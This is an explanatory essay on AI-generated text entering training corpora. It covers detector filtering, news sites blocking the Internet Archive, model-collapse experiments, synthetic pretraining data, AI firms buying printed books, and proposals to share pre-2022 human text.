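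Suppose 30 per cent of the documents in a hypothetical corpus of one million are generated. A detector that wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of human texts and misses 1 per cent of generated ones would keep 696,500 of the 700,000 human documents and let through 3,000 of the 300,000 generated ones. About 0.4 per cent of the remaining 699,500 documents would then be generated, close to the higher estimate for later text in the Polish corpus. If the 300,000 were instead human drafts polished by a model, and the detector missed 18 per cent of them, they would make up about 7 per cent of the remaining documents. Checking the million documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol would cost roughly $27,000 at the prices Desai and colleagues give, against $376,000 at Pangram's list price.

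A remainder of 0.4 per cent would satisfy most users, but filtering with a detector also biases word counts. A detector rejects the human texts that most resemble a model's prose, so the 3,500 it discards probably use words like "meticulous" more often than average. The remaining corpus will understate how often people use those words. Selecting by date avoids this because it doesn't depend on a text's style.

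Detectors don't remove the need for old text either, because researchers test them on it as known human writing. Jabarian and Imas used only passages from before 2020, and novels from before 2000. Epoch AI used its pre-2022 snapshots. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays submitted before ChatGPT's release as AI, but that the error rates rose when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". Researchers can collect new human text by watching people write, but only slowly and in small amounts.

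Tests on old text can't fully show how well detectors work on new writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, a much higher rate than on the older documents. It may have been wrong about them, or it may have caught text from newer models that Pangram missed. It's unclear which, because nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the articles.

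### Publishers and the Internet Archive

All this depends on somebody having kept the old text, and the Internet Archive, the largest public collection of old web pages, has begun to lose access to the news. By early 2026 The New York Times was blocking the Archive's crawler, the program that copies web pages. *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* reports that The Guardian, the Financial Times and USA Today have also confirmed that they are ending the Archive's access. Sandlin's *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (2026) cites a Forbes count of 23 major news sites that block the crawler. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) covers a separate count of local American sites by Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism.

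The publishers worry that AI companies will take articles from the Archive for training without paying for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied in March 2026 that the Archive doesn't build commercial AI and that publishers should settle their dispute with AI companies in court. It argued that American courts already allow copying for purposes such as building a searchable index, and that this should protect archives however the courts rule on AI training. It also pointed out that news sites edit and remove articles, sometimes without saying so, and that the Archive's copy is often the only record of the original wording. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive.

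If publishers only block the Internet Archive's crawler, the copies it made before 2022 remain, and the EFF's warning that blocking could destroy decades of documentation is overstated. The Archive would still miss all later news from those publishers and any older articles it had not yet copied. A publisher could then revise a 2015 article with a chatbot, and if no earlier copy existed, no outsider could show that it had changed.

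Timestamping could solve part of this problem without giving AI companies anything to train on, since a hash reveals nothing useful about the text. The New York Times could print a hash of its entire archive in tomorrow's paper. This would expose any later change to an article that the newspaper agreed to show, though it wouldn't prove that the articles were unaltered before tomorrow or let anyone read them.

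## Whether AI developers need pre-2022 text

AI companies want more text, as the publishers who block the Internet Archive fear, but it is less clear that they need text from before 2022. The usual argument that they do is based on model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually get worse.

### How model collapse works

The term "model collapse" comes from *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 paper by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson and five colleagues. Anderson wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that they had first called the effect "model dementia". The version published in Nature, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), argues that training models carelessly on generated text damages them irreversibly, and that they lose rare things first.

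A bell curve shows why. If you draw 100 numbers from one, you can fit a new curve to them using their average and their variance, which is the mean squared distance from that average. The numbers lie a little closer to their own average than to the original curve's centre, so the fitted variance is typically too small, by 1 per cent on average. If you then discard the numbers, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original.

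Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, so the curve collapses. The variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average from falling.

Models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety more slowly when each round uses a larger sample. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that a bell curve loses its spread after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. The time a model takes to forget a word is about proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. Even if a model reproduced every frequency perfectly, a word that occurred once would have about a 37 per cent chance of being absent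 from the next corpus of the same size, compared with about 1 in 22,000 for a word that occurred ten times.

Real models also make errors of their own, so Shumailov and colleagues tested one. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model generate a continuation for every passage in the training set, and trained the next model on the resulting artificial set, which was the same size as the original. They scored each model by its perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next word, so lower is better.

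In the experiment that made model collapse famous, a little old text prevented most of the damage. When the team kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. Performance declined only slightly when they put a random 10 per cent of the original text back in each round and trained for twice as long.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

In both the bell curve example and the harsher of the two experiments, the old data is discarded after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of stories as large as the original. In one version they replaced the old set with the new one, and in the other they added the new set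 to all the earlier data.

Replacing the original stories with generated ones made each successive model worse at predicting stories it had not seen. Models did not get worse when the generated stories were added to the originals, even though four fifths of the fifth model's training text came from earlier models. The larger amount of text can't fully explain this, because models trained on equally large sets of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

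Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error exactly for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is *c*, the error of the *n*th model is:

- *c* × *n*, if each new dataset replaces the last
- *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), if each new dataset joins the old ones

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulation has multiplied it by 1.63. Accumulation adds less error because the data added in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total at that point, and squaring the error reduces the effect of their noise to 1/*i*².

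The "real" stories in this experiment were also generated text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The experiment shows that keeping the first dataset protects later models, but it can't show whether a person needs to have written that dataset.

The way developers build corpora is closer to accumulation than to replacement. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, and the older text remained available as newer text appeared. In one respect the experiment overstates the problem, because it adds no new human writing after the first round. A developer who used only the latest copy of the web would come closer to replacement, though even that copy includes many old pages.

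Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of them contradictory, and argue that the widespread fear of it rests on a misreading of the evidence. (Schaeffer was also an author of the TinyStories paper.) The definition matters because a model's average error can stay low while it stops producing rare things. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the original photographs slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. A developer who cares about a rare language or an obscure subject therefore has more reason to keep old text than the average scores suggest.

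### Generated text that developers add on purpose

Many developers now generate training text deliberately, often by having a model rewrite existing web pages. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues tested the effect by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The generated text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbook chapters that it had written from keywords or outlines. They mixed each kind with ordinary web text and measured the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on varied English texts kept out of training.

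| Generated text | One third of the mixture | Two thirds | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone, with enough data | Similar to one third | No better than web text alone |
| Textbook chapters | Better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than web text alone | Clearly worse than web text alone |

In tests by Kang and colleagues, the best share of rephrased text in the training data settled at around 30 per cent. Rephrasing helped partly because their web text was unfiltered, and rewriting it in clear English also cleaned it. They tested only one round of generated text, and their projections suggest that a high share of it works less well for larger models.

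*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and uses generated text alone. Its research team, led from the French company Pleias, started with about 80 million tokens, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and had models turn them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. They trained a model of about 600 million parameters on this generated text, and two otherwise identical models on human text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. The model trained on generated text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions.

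This comparison favours the generated corpus, because a much stronger model had supplied it with examples of good answers. The other two models practised answering questions only in a short second stage, and they did no better than chance on a standard test of general knowledge. On multiple choice, the model trained on generated text scored 4.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B, an openly available model of similar size, though Qwen was trained on at least 80 times as much text. The model trained on generated text was weakest on questions that needed broad knowledge of the web.

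Generated text therefore doesn't always harm the models trained on it. But in both studies, the researchers chose the source material and controlled what the model did with it. Someone who fills a website with machine-written product reviews does neither, so the results don't necessarily apply to text collected by a crawler.

### Comparing old and new copies of the web

The direct test would be to train identical models on web text from before and after 2022. The AI company Hugging Face, which made the public training corpus FineWeb, ran a similar test in 2024. It trained small models, each on a single dated copy of the web, and those trained on the newest copies performed at least as well as those trained on older ones. The newest copies contained much less AI-generated text than the web does now, so the result is weak evidence about a copy made in 2026.

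Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was growing faster each year. If their estimate for August 2026 is right, a corpus drawn half from that month and half from before 2022 would have such text on about 12 per cent of its pages, before any filtering with detectors. That is well below the 30 per cent that Kang and colleagues found useful, but they used text that a model had written for training.

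A fair test today would use the same amount of text and the same filters for each crawl date. It would also avoid questions that reward knowledge of recent events, because a newer crawl could otherwise score higher for its newer facts, even if its prose is worse for training.

Models kept improving quickly through 2026, which rules out the rapid general decline that some people had predicted. This improvement doesn't show that generated web pages are harmless, because developers were changing their methods and data at the same time, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much better the models would have been if the web had contained fewer of them.

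### The market for old books

If developers badly needed pre-2022 text, they would presumably pay for it. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a large database of published books, was offering to source printed books for AI training. According to TechSpot, ISBNdb advertised lots of 1,000 to 1 million books, promised to keep buyers' names secret, and called print from before language models "structurally guaranteed" to be free of generated text. This is a reasonable selling point, because nobody can revise a page after it is printed.

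Nine days after the first report, ISBNdb said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. 404 Media reported that the company called the offer "a test of market interest" and took the page down. The advertisement shows what one company thought AI developers might want, but it is not evidence that any of them took up the offer.

The evidence is better for two buyers, including Anthropic. Court records show that the company bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*). Anthropic says it buys through ordinary commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

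The other buyer is Amazon. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), a bookseller agreed to hide a tracking device in an anonymous order of about 1,000 books. The device ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees of Amazon's scanning operation said their whole job was to cut up and scan books. Amazon said only that it buys books to help develop and improve its products and services, and would not confirm to GeekWire that this meant training AI.

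Most other reports come from booksellers who don't know who their customers are. One told 404 Media that his sales had risen since April from about 20 books a week to hundreds (Toohey, 2026, *AI companies are buying up old books*). Jessica DuPont of Half Moon Books in New York State went from about three online orders a day to dozens, according to a New York Times report relayed in Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026). The sellers may well be right to suspect AI training, but bulk orders can have other explanations. Zoom Books, a Canadian company named in some of the European reports, says it was buying for its normal recycling and resale business.

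Neither Amazon's statement nor Anthropic's gives the age of the books as a reason for buying them, and there are other good reasons. Maiberg points out that much of the text in printed books isn't on the web, and that it comes conveniently organised. Editors have usually checked it too. Buying books is also legally safer than downloading pirated copies. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use under American copyright law for Anthropic to scan books it had bought and train on them. Anthropic settled separate claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

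The pattern of orders also suggests that buyers care more about collecting as many books as possible than about avoiding AI-generated text. Some sellers believe that AI companies are working through the whole list of ISBNs, the identifying numbers on modern books. According to FlowingData, one seller noticed that the large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN. A buyer worried only about generated text would have no reason to avoid a book from 1920, though books with ISBNs are easier to order in bulk.

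A company called 2077AI sent Dutch booksellers a list of 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, and asked for the cost of shipping them to China. This request is harder to interpret because a buyer who wanted the newest text that was almost certainly human would choose those years, but so might one filling a gap in a collection of recent textbooks. 2077AI did not answer Sataua's questions.

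### Whether early scrapers have an advantage

In his 2023 post, Anderson expected model collapse to favor companies that had already scraped the web and those that controlled the places where large numbers of people interact, because generated text would make the web less useful for training. He added that AI start-ups were already "hammering the Internet Archive" for data.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher on ethics in mathematics, and seven colleagues in law and AI developed the argument that pre-2022 text gives established AI companies an advantage over newcomers. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, summarises their 2024 paper. A company that collected its text before 2022 has a nearly clean copy of the web. A newcomer has to collect text from a contaminated web, and can't always trust the dates on old pages. Established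 companies also have millions of users whose ratings help improve their models, and better models attract more users. Burden and colleagues worry that no ordinary investment could overcome these advantages, and that a few companies would then control the market.

They find existing law poorly suited to the problem. Under European competition law, a newcomer would have to prove that a company was dominant and had abused its position by refusing access to its data without good reason. Such cases take years, and the company could cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy to justify refusing. In 2021, Germany introduced a rule specifically for access to data, but it has not yet proved effective. Start-ups that depend on venture capital rarely plan for a long lawsuit against a company they may need as a partner.

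Burden and colleagues therefore propose requiring companies with large clean datasets to share them, for a fee based on reasonable costs, with anyone who can show a need. If the material is sensitive, newcomers could train their models where the data are stored, so that the data never leave. A trusted body, perhaps an international organisation, would hold whatever pre-2022 text it could gather, and a global fund would collect royalties and pass some of them to the main contributors. Non-commercial researchers might pay nothing.

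The proposal acknowledges that such a store would be dangerous. A thief could steal a great deal of personal information at once, and an attacker could secretly insert bad data into the copy that everyone relied on. The body in charge would have to stay secure, solvent and politically independent for decades. The proposal also leaves open how badly contamination will affect future models, but argues for acting now because the harm would be hard to undo later.

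The main weakness of their case is that much clean text is already public. Kang and colleagues took their web text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and researchers released two other large training corpora, C4 and The Pile, in 2020. The August 2022 Wikipedia is also free to download. Anyone who copies these collections has the same text as a company that saved it at the time. If the accumulation results hold for large models, a newcomer could add recent pages to them without much harm. However, *It's All Training* notes that copyright worries have led to removals from open training sets, and news sites limit what the Internet Archive can add by blocking it.

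Newcomers can also buy more of the advantage than Burden and colleagues allowed when they wrote that methods for finding generated text were not very effective. The best detectors now catch most of it, so a newcomer can use one to filter recent pages. It can also buy and scan books, as Amazon does. In the same way, clean new steel largely replaced old plate.

E-mail services, messaging apps and grammar checkers handled enormous amounts of private human text before 2022, and no public snapshot contains it. Their owners may have a lasting advantage if they are allowed to train on it. Forcing them to share it would reduce that advantage by giving more companies access to people's private messages.
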